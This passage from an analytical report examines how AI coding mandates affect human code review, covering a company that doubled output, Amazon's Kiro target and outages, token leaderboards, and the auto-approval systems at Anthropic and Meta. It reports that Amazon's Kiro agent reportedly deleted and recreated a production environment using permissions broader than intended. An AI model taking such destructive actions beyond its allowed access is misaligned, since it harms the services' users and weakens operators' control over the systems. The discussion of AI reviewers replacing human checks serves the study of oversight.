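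The rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same report. Monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent, so for incidents per pull request to have more than tripled, the number of pull requests would have to have fallen by over half. Yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16 per cent. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or from averages of percentages that a few extreme teams dominate. Faros also reported only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out whatever didn't change. Its data include the live failures that He and colleagues could not observe, and these all indicate worse quality. They are therefore a reason not to be very reassured by flat revert rates, but a poor guide to how much quality declined.

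### How much of this the mandate caused

The chief technology officer set the target for everyone at the company on the same day, so he and his colleagues had no group without it to compare against. They could study the effect of AI use itself by comparing developers who took it up at different times.

The small change at the mandate date may understate the order's effect. Many more developers started using AI after the mandate, presumably some of them because of it, so part of the effect the study attributes to adoption could be an indirect effect of the mandate. But AI companies released three major models during the study, and many developers might have started using the tools without being told to.

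The researchers tried to separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. They tested their method on a made-up model release in August 2025, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The method was evidently picking up general trends over time, and the researchers concluded that they could not isolate the effects of the models.

The evidence on what caused the changes in review is even weaker. The company-wide figures are one monthly series with no comparison group, and the company might have bought AI review tools without any target. The company was also unusually well suited to AI coding, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated increase in output from adoption was only about 12 per cent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A firm with mostly old code might see a smaller increase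 in pull requests and less strain on its reviewers.

The case shows that human review thinned out while output grew faster than the number of reviewers. That would probably happen in any company where output doubled, even without a target, since each reviewer would have more code to review. A target can still make it worse by rewarding one task and not the other, as in the two-task model. This company's target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for reviewing someone else's. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed at the other company mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week as the kind of number that may count for more in performance reviews. Another complained that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and do not factor in code review.

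### The productivity pressure paradox

Managers who raise targets because staff have AI tools may also delay the gains they hope for. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers from 27 teams at a large software company. From each team they chose one person who used the AI coding tool often and one who used it much less. Over two months, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days, compared with 5.5 for the others. Because each pair shared a manager and a codebase, differences between them could not come simply from being on different teams.

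Many of the developers said managers expected more from them because they had the tools. This often meant tighter deadlines, which left little time for learning what the tools were good at. So they went back to the methods they already knew, and the expected gains didn't come. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox", in which people don't have time to learn the skills that would save them time. One developer described it as a chicken-and-egg problem, because getting better at writing prompts would first mean losing some productivity.

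The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target, so pressure doesn't always prevent the gains. Its experience fits the idea that learning takes a long time, since developers' output had doubled only after about nine months with the tools, and heavy users pulled well ahead of light ones. It is impossible to say whether developers would have doubled their output sooner with a lower target and more time to practise. The interviews can't show this either, because they record only how developers understood their situation.

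Miller and colleagues studied how developers learn to use AI but did not look at code review. Reviewers have something to learn too, because the mistakes in AI-written code are not always obvious. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40 per cent said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26 per cent said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Reviewers could learn from such cases by going back to see what they missed, but this is easy to skip when the queue has doubled.

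### Reviewers' load elsewhere

Other evidence from 2026 agrees that reviewers are under more strain, but disagrees about whether they are reviewing less.

The survey by Newman and colleagues is the closest match because it also concerns a large commercial employer, though that employer had no known order to double output. Of the respondents who could compare, 56 per cent said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become more difficult since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 per cent said it had become less difficult. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42 per cent and decreased for 13 per cent. There was no clear change in how often code was merged before respondents could give a review they had wanted to give. Only about 9 per cent of the people contacted responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

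The survey also casts doubt on whether AI review relieves reviewers. Most respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes an analysis of AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. However, by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of the early-2024 level on changes without detected AI use, and to 36 per cent on changes with it. The drop resembles the shift towards silent approvals. But regular contributors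 were also submitting far more code, a median increase of 183 per cent, so comments per line could have fallen steeply even if reviewers wrote as many as before.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, over half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 per cent, the usual level for human-written pull requests. Maintainers seem to have trusted the agents' work at first and then started checking it like anyone else's. Two of the researchers also worked on the study of the company with the mandate, so differences in the researchers' outlook are unlikely to explain the contrast. Open-source maintainers usually have no employer counting their merges, which might be part of the reason, but the projects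 differ from the company in many other ways.

Their result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had told the agent to write the change examined it, and the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 22 per cent. Agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as the author, but more if they count as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. They conclude that findings so far conflict on whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

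Human review can increase after a project adds an AI reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's automated reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests and wrote about 14 per cent more comments on each. This was extra work for the maintainers, which may not be what they wanted from the tool. At the company with the mandate, AI review arrived while the load on each reviewer was doubling, and it replaced some of the human review.

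## Amazon's AI usage target, leaderboard and outages

He and colleagues could study the software company's order through its own records, but outsiders have to piece together what happened at Amazon from company statements, leaked documents and anonymous employees. These sources disagree about some of the main events. There is also less evidence than the amount of press coverage suggests, because many articles retell the same few Financial Times reports.

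### A target of 80 per cent

In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, an AI coding agent that can change software and computer systems itself as well as suggest changes. That November the company encouraged its engineers to use Kiro instead of other companies' tools, according to an internal memo described in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

Amazon's leadership also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engadget mentions the goal in connection with Kiro, while *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes a target for more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI each week. Neither article cites a document or named person for the figure, but Amazon did not dispute it in its published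 replies to the Financial Times.

This target is easy to meet, since one session a week is enough. Matt Garman, who heads the cloud-computing division Amazon Web Services (AWS), said on a podcast that around 80 per cent of the firm's developers used AI "in some way" every day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. If so, a weekly target for AI in general would have changed little, though a target for Kiro alone might have moved people away from tools they preferred. An Amazon spokesperson has since said that 83 per cent of engineers use Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

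Some employees describe much heavier demands. One engineer told the Guardian that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", as quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. That throughput target would strain reviewers far more than a weekly-use goal. In March 2026, more than half a dozen current and former staff told the Guardian that Amazon was pressing them to use AI in all their work and tracking whether they did, according to beSpacific's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. These are anonymous accounts from a few people in a very large workforce, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

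### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Amazon and its critics agree that an AWS service went down in mid-December 2025. GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention in two recent outages, and called both "small but entirely foreseeable".

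Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026, blaming the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions that determines what an account can do). It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. According to Amazon, computing, storage, databases and AI services were unaffected, and no customers contacted the company about the interruption. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change.

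Amazon also called the report of a second AWS event entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so that dispute is about which division had the incident.

The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. Engadget reports that Amazon doesn't deny engineers were using Kiro, but calls this a "coincidence". Kiro may well have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so only because of the misconfigured role. Human review is still relevant if the cause was user error, since one reason to have a second person check a change is to catch such errors.

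### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). There were outages on 2 March and 5 March. During the second, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

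On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, reviewed the outages at his weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for that meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the later one omitted this. In other leaked documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

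Amazon replied in a second public statement that the outages were unrelated to one another, that none involved AWS, and that reviewing them was a routine part of the meeting. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its own systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

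Amazon's reply doesn't directly contradict the deleted line, because the reply was about outages from one week and the line was about a pattern over more than five months. The two versions alone aren't enough to tell whether the line was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Calling the wiki incident unrelated to AI is a stretch, since an AI tool supplied the bad advice, although an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake.

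### Which human checks failed

| Outage | Human check that should have applied | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Sign-off by two people | Bypassed through an operator's permissions |
| Retail, 2 March 2026 | Authorisation by two people | Unclear |
| Retail, 5 March 2026 | Formal approval process for changes | Bypassed |

Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, according to Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In December, however, it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro also requests authorisation before taking any action by default, but that users configure which actions it can take. It is unclear whether Kiro asked before it deleted the environment. If it did and the engineer agreed, one human review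 took place and failed. The anonymous claim that engineers let the agent work without intervention suggests there was no such review.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems, so review had presumably been optional for at least some people with that access. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an AI agent.

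The evidence on the March checks comes from leaked documents, which reportedly said that two-person authorisation was sometimes lacking or bypassed and that the change behind the 5 March outage skipped a formal approval process. The remark about two-person authorisation is too general to show whether anyone reviewed the change that caused the 2 March outage.

Amazon's account of the wiki incident, which gives no date, involves a less formal check. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice is the first to review the answer and has to confirm that it is still correct, but approval software doesn't record whether they did. A rule requiring review of AI-written code would not have helped, because by Amazon's account the incident involved no AI-written code.

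The failures reported in these accounts concern the share of changes that somebody reviews, rather than the catch rate. None of the accounts describes an overloaded reviewer skimming and approving a faulty change, the main worry at the software company that doubled its output. A company can fix missing reviews fairly easily by having its software refuse any change without a second approval. Investigators also notice missing reviews more easily, because a skipped approval leaves a gap in the log and a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. There may therefore have been careless approvals at Amazon that nobody reported.

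### Ninety days of stricter rules

Amazon then announced a 90-day "code safety reset", according to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report on internal documents. The reset covered 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. Treadwell also wrote about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

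The Financial Times reported another, much better-known rule, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers need no such sign-off, and its public statement calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The denial is compatible with the 90-day reset if the reset applied to all changes to the listed systems, with or without AI.

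Requiring two reviews doesn't guarantee catching more errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 per cent of faulty changes. A second, working independently and just as carefully, would catch 60 per cent of what the first missed, for a total of 84 per cent. But each might relax because the other is also looking. If each then caught only 35 per cent, together they would catch about 58 per cent, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer. The rule also takes more reviewing time, which matters if teams are already short of it.

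### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

"Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, usually to look productive or climb a ranking. Amazon's ranking was Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that scored staff on their Kiro activity, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Employees told the Financial Times in May 2026 that colleagues were running AI on trivial tasks to raise their scores. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers looked at them anyway, according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). Employees also admitted cheating to 404 Media, including one who cheated after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

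A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models, according to Munis (2026) in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. It showed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend". Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. The top user had 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which Munis calculates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. These totals don't show how much of the work was useful. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive.

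Unlike MedTech's fixed quota, a leaderboard has no number at which people can stop, and each person who pads their usage makes it harder for others to keep their place. However, agents can do the padding while the employee does something else. Padding therefore wastes a lot of computing but perhaps little of the time that people need for review, unless a colleague has to read the results. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive has complained of that problem, calling AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review "slop grenades".

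The two leaderboards closed for different stated reasons. Meta's Claudeonomics went down two days after The Information reported on it. According to its closing message, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee took it down without being asked by the company. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, gives a different explanation, that Meta and Amazon both scrapped their tracking after staff set bots to useless tasks. For Meta, the closing message is better evidence, though its writer may not have given every reason.

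Amazon closed Kirorank on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a beta version that only some employees used. The company said that it generally tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity. According to 404 Media, the internal announcement said that the leaderboard was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Treadwell reportedly asked staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", which suggests that padding played some part in the decision. Amazon did not mention harm to human review.

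### The revised engineering guidelines

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to its engineers about new guidelines for their role. Terkowitz writes on behalf of senior engineers across the company, who recommend judging people by long-term outcomes. They call token usage, tool adoption and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. But they also report that usage measures correlate well with the results that matter, and they consider it appropriate for engineers to use them carefully when thinking about their careers.

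The memo allows engineers not to use AI if the current tools don't help with their work. It calls this "a finding, not a failing", and says they should document why and tell their manager. This is better than a quota, which requires employees to use the tool whether or not it helps. However, according to Tilo, the memo also warns that teams and individuals who don't adopt AI or increase their output are "falling behind". An engineer who hopes for promotion will probably pay more attention to the warning.

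Amazon's managers are to look at AI users at the 10th and 90th percentiles, to find out why the lowest users aren't using it effectively and whether the highest are delivering correspondingly more. Checking the highest users is a sensible defence against tokenmaxxing, since running an agent on pointless tasks raises token use but not delivery. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Neither approach would show whether anyone had checked that code properly.

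A count of reviews at least gives engineers credit for reviewing, unlike the software company's target. But the fastest way to raise that count is to approve changes without reading them. Tilo notes that the memo does not specify whether any of these numbers enter formal performance reviews. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the guidelines as emphasising results for customers over the amount of AI that engineers use. That description is fair, but the accompanying memo leaves considerable scope for using usage figures.

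### Did the target cause the outages?

The case against the target is that it led engineers to use more AI, which weakened the human checks on their work, and that an outage followed when a check was missing. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The target plausibly increased use, but this is uncertain. Many developers would have used AI anyway, and Garman's figure suggests that most already did. The push towards Kiro in particular may have mattered more, since Kiro was the tool engineers were using in December. The cheating on Kirorank shows that some people responded to pressure from a leaderboard and from managers' remarks, but a weekly-use goal may have had much less effect.

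The claim that greater AI use weakened checks has the least support. There are no figures for Amazon like those He and colleagues collected on how many changes went without human review. An engineer in the retail division told the Guardian that pressure to use AI had led to worse code and more work, and another employee said that checking and correcting AI output often took longer than doing the task, according to People Matters. Both remarks are consistent with reviewers having too much to check. But the reported failures involved excessive permissions and skipped procedures, and engineers may have been skipping procedures since long before Kiro existed, in which case the usage target can't be the reason.

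The link between missing checks and outages is stronger. Amazon responded to the December interruption by requiring peer review, and reportedly to the March outages by requiring two reviews, so its managers evidently thought review could prevent such failures. But a second person might have approved the same changes.

The best-supported alternative explanation is that Amazon gave people and tools too much power to change live systems without safeguards. Amazon blames the December event on a misconfigured role and one of the March events on systems that let an error spread. Treadwell's leaked remarks about AI safeguards also support this explanation. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* similarly blames reliance on powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards. This explanation doesn't depend on a usage target. Large outages can also happen without generative AI. In October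 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and other services, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Last Week in AWS objects that mandatory peer review requires the same people Amazon has been laying off. The timing fits, since the December interruption came after the first round and the March outages came after both. But the totals don't show how many of those laid off had reviewed code, or whether the teams behind the outages lost anyone.

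These explanations may also be connected. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would mean fewer employees. Managers who believe this have a reason to push AI tools, expect more work from each engineer and cut jobs at the same time. If so, the usage target would be one sign of the pressure rather than its main source. The target could still have done harm by getting people to use agents before the safeguards were ready. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, made a similar point to Rogelberg, objecting to "speed for its own sake" but not to deploying AI. This explanation fits the December interruption best, because an agent took the action and Amazon tightened the rules only afterwards.

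Amazon tracks how much each team uses AI and reviews its incidents, so it could test much of this with its own records. It could compare how often AI-assisted and other changes cause incidents in the same systems, and check whether approvals were missing more often after it introduced the target.

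## How Anthropic and Meta decide which code a person must review

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring more human review, while Anthropic and Meta have written rules that let some changes to their software reach users without a colleague reading them. At the software company that doubled its output, review declined largely because reviewers couldn't keep up. A written rule is at least more honest, because nobody has to record a review that didn't really happen. Its safety depends on how well it identifies risky changes and on what catches the errors in the rest.

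### A change's path through Anthropic's process

Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes what happens to each change. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug that freezes the program when someone pastes in a long document. Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the changed lines, starting without the first one's working history.

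Once the engineer opens the pull request, the standard automated tests must pass. Several AI agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each suspected bug is real. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

A classifier also reads the change and determines whether nobody, one person or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the program that installs updates on users' machines, and the files that control the automated tests among them. Those files matter because a change to them could switch off other checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's approval.

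After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and the team then releases it to users gradually. The team puts new features behind flags, which let it turn a feature off without a new release. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. The team's rule is "You land it, you own it", where landing means merging, so an engineer can't blame Claude for a bad fix.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop. That person can be the author, so an ordinary change may have no independent human reviewer. The team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. Wang argues that if reverts or incidents become more frequent, the team has only moved human time from reviewing code to repairing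 it.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, total reverts would have risen by a fifth, which is still a good result for a team whose output doubled. There was no comparison group, so better models or better tests may explain the improvement, and the results don't show that the human reviews the team gave up were useless.

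The process has also had some odd failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The article also mentions an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code, and it notes a control that the team says it doesn't yet have.

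According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for the AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves the reviewer's score. This gives the team a rough estimate of how often the AI reviewer catches the kinds of failure the team has already had, an estimate that few employers have for their human reviewers.

Anthropic is more cautious in what it tells customers. Its *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, tells them to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. According to the company's documentation, AI findings in its managed review service neither approve nor block a change. The extra caution may be justified, because a customer could have weaker tests and no quick way to undo a mistake. The Claude Code team's results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a company that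 copied only the tier with no human approval.

### Meta's RADAR system

Meta (2022) said publicly that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (a diff is Meta's name for a proposed change). By 2026 it had a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) that merges some changes with no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that in one year changes per developer rose by 51 per cent and the length of the changes that people merged rose by 106 per cent. Together these increases imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

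RADAR first excludes certain code, such as anything subject to US financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile, so at P20 only the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest scores can pass. Finally, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe kinds, such as deleting unused code or adding a test, and risky kinds, such as a likely bug or a security hole. A person must review the change unless the model finds only safe kinds of edit and gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

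The rules are stricter for code that people write than for code from some automated sources:

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | AI reads each change? | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that makes the same edit everywhere | None | No | None, but people approve the script |
| AI agent using an approved preset prompt | P50 | Yes | None required |
| Other AI agents | P20 | Yes | None required |
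| Human author | P5 | Yes | After merging, or none if it passes stricter checks |

A preset prompt for removing unused code produces thousands of similar changes, so Meta can judge it by its record. To qualify, a prompt must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. Meta also limits how many changes each prompt can merge in a day and holds its AI-written changes for a set time before merging so that a person can still reject them.

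By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

Those comparisons are weak evidence of whether automated review works as well as human review, because RADAR gets the changes that were already least likely to cause incidents. For example, the researchers describe a risk score that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent would then contain only 40 per cent of the incident-causing changes, so an unflagged change would be about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, before anybody had reviewed either. RADAR selects from the safer changes and then filters again, so its changes could have a very low incident rate even if the AI reviewer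 never caught a bug.

Meta could settle this by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. Instead, it had experts review the incidents by hand, which is a more limited check. They seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the incidents, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded. Their judgment is more relevant than the ratios, but they were assessing their own company's system.

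The evidence on relaxing the threshold is weaker still. Meta moved it from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making the software less safe. But they give the same two ratios only for all 535,290 changes together, not separately for before and after the move. The newly eligible changes are by definition riskier than those that already qualified, and a problem among them might not show up in the combined ratios.

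They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 per cent reduction would bring the time to zero. Perhaps they meant that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The reported 35 per cent reduction in median time waiting for and undergoing review is much smaller, but at least possible.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for building AI models, and many of its developers work at Meta. RADAR excludes open-source code, so PyTorch planned its own version. In a playbook on AI coding, PyTorch (2026) promised to limit automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. The project said it wanted to make easy changes less tedious without lowering the standard for merging.

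GreenLight, Meta's auto-approval system for PyTorch, combines safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, as RADAR does, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). There don't seem to be any published figures yet on reverts or incidents among the changes it approves. RADAR's approvals were good inside Meta, according to the playbook, but that may not carry over to open-source code, which has different contributors and different tests.

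The restriction to maintainers is an important safeguard. The playbook also expects people who use AI instead of writing code by hand to read every line themselves. If they do, one competent person has read each change that GreenLight approves, though that person is not an independent reviewer.

Other companies have adopted similar rules. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19 per cent of the company's pull requests merge without a human reviewer. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives a much higher figure for one large repository. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, now lets its Copilot tool approve pull requests if an administrator turns the feature on, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

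### The argument for reviewing by risk

These systems rest on roughly the same argument:

1. People are inconsistent when they have to approve many similar changes.
2. Their attention is limited, and code now arrives faster than they can read it.
3. Software can tell in advance, well enough, which changes are risky.
4. In low-risk changes, automated checks and quick reversal can deal with most of the errors that people would have caught.
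5. So people should spend their time on the risky changes and let the others merge without them.

Meta's backlog and the doubled load per reviewer at the software company are good evidence that reviewers' attention is limited. Anthropic has the same problem. According to an interview from the technology publisher O'Reilly, its engineers produce roughly 200 per cent more code than a year earlier, and review is the main constraint.

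The claim about inconsistency is plausible but harder to prove. Silent approvals and developers' remarks about rubber-stamping suggest it, but neither shows what share of defects reviewers catch. North, in *Review is the bottleneck now*, a post on the software company Rewind's blog, remembers review as a step in which a colleague "glances at your diff, nods, and you merge", but that is one engineer's impression. A company's outage record can't prove the claim either. If people approve nearly every change, nearly every outage will follow a human approval, however good the reviewers are. And once a company sends only its riskiest changes to people, those changes should cause most of its outages.

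How much the company gains depends mainly on how well it sorts the code. In the earlier example, a team that properly reviewed a random half of its 3,000 items let 90 of the 150 faulty ones through. If a classifier instead puts 120 of the 150 in the half that people read, and they still catch 80 per cent of the faulty items they read, they catch 96 and let 54 through, with no extra reviewing time. If the classifier is no better than chance, 90 get through again, and the team may not notice because the written rule looks just as careful.

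Risk-based rules determine which changes people see, but they don't make anyone read more carefully. A reviewer who knows that a change has already passed the tests and two AI reviews may assume there is nothing left to find. This automation bias could be worse here than in ordinary code review because so many checks come first. On the other hand, if most changes don't need human approval, a request for it is a warning that could make the reviewer more careful. Neither Anthropic's headline figures nor Meta's show which effect is stronger.

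Some bad changes aren't risky in the sense these systems measure. A pointless change may never cause an incident, but people still have to maintain it. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source database engine Apache DataFusion, often sees AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. His complaint in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) is partly about volume. The project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours.

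In response to that flood, PyTorch reserves automatic approval for maintainers, who have a better idea of what the project needs. A company can also assume that its employees had some reason for a change. But this leaves the judgement to the author, who may be running several agents at once and under pressure to merge. Lamb knows of no valuable production system that AI agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. Claude Code comes close, but people still approve the riskier changes to its code.

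### Reverts and incidents as a safety limit

Anthropic's rule is a sensible response to the two-task problem. The team credits itself for saving reviewers' time, but it also measures damage that less review might cause. This works only if most of that damage shows up as reverts and incidents.

Reverts are an especially unreliable measure in a process like Anthropic's. Counting them misses any fault that engineers fix with a further change, as at the software company, and here the team can also turn off a feature's flag instead. A team that gets better at using flags could therefore see its revert rate fall without writing better code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps at Meta, where engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and may revert a harmless change as a precaution.

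Incidents matter more, but they are rare, so a change in their rate is hard to notice. A team that merges 1,000 changes a week and has one incident per 1,000 changes would expect 13 incidents in a quarter. If weaker review raised the rate by 30 per cent, it would expect about 17, but chance could easily produce 17 at the old rate. A team that keeps reducing human review until incidents visibly rise will probably reduce it too far before noticing.

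Both measures also miss damage that takes time to appear, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. This is a reason to slowly examine a random sample of the changes that merged without human review and count the faults, rather than have people read every line, since a hurried reviewer would often miss such faults too.

Wang describes the limit in terms of incidents per change. That is the right measure of how good review is, but users would reasonably care about the total number of incidents, which doubles if a company merges twice as many changes at the same rate.

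### Who sets the threshold

Each organisation within Meta can choose how much risk to accept. One, called OrgA in the study, relaxed the threshold for automated changes so far that the score effectively had no effect, which left the decision to the AI reviewer. The organisations with the longest review queues have the strongest reason to do this, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

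There is still a good case for letting them choose the threshold, because they know their own code and have to deal with the failures. The prompts that generate automated changes are also subject to a fixed rule, under which one incident within 60 days disqualifies a prompt. Adams and colleagues don't describe a manager loosening a threshold to meet a deadline. But such a change would probably be recorded as a routine adjustment, and the study's reason for automating review was that too much code was waiting for it.

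Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, introduced its rule more gradually. At first, its agent labelled changes as low or high risk without affecting what happened to them, and the company spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions until the labels matched its own assessments well enough. Engineers could then see each label and mark it as wrong. After that, Vercel let the agent approve low-risk changes, though authors can still ask for a human reviewer. This gradual rollout is a good way to find obvious mistakes in the classifier, but it tests whether the labels match the staff's judgement of risk, and the staff may miss the same risks. Meta's score has the advantage of predicting actual incidents.

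Commercial interest is another reason for caution about the published results. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026, a month after describing its own process. Because Anthropic sells AI review, it benefits if readers conclude that human review is the bottleneck, though this doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

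### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

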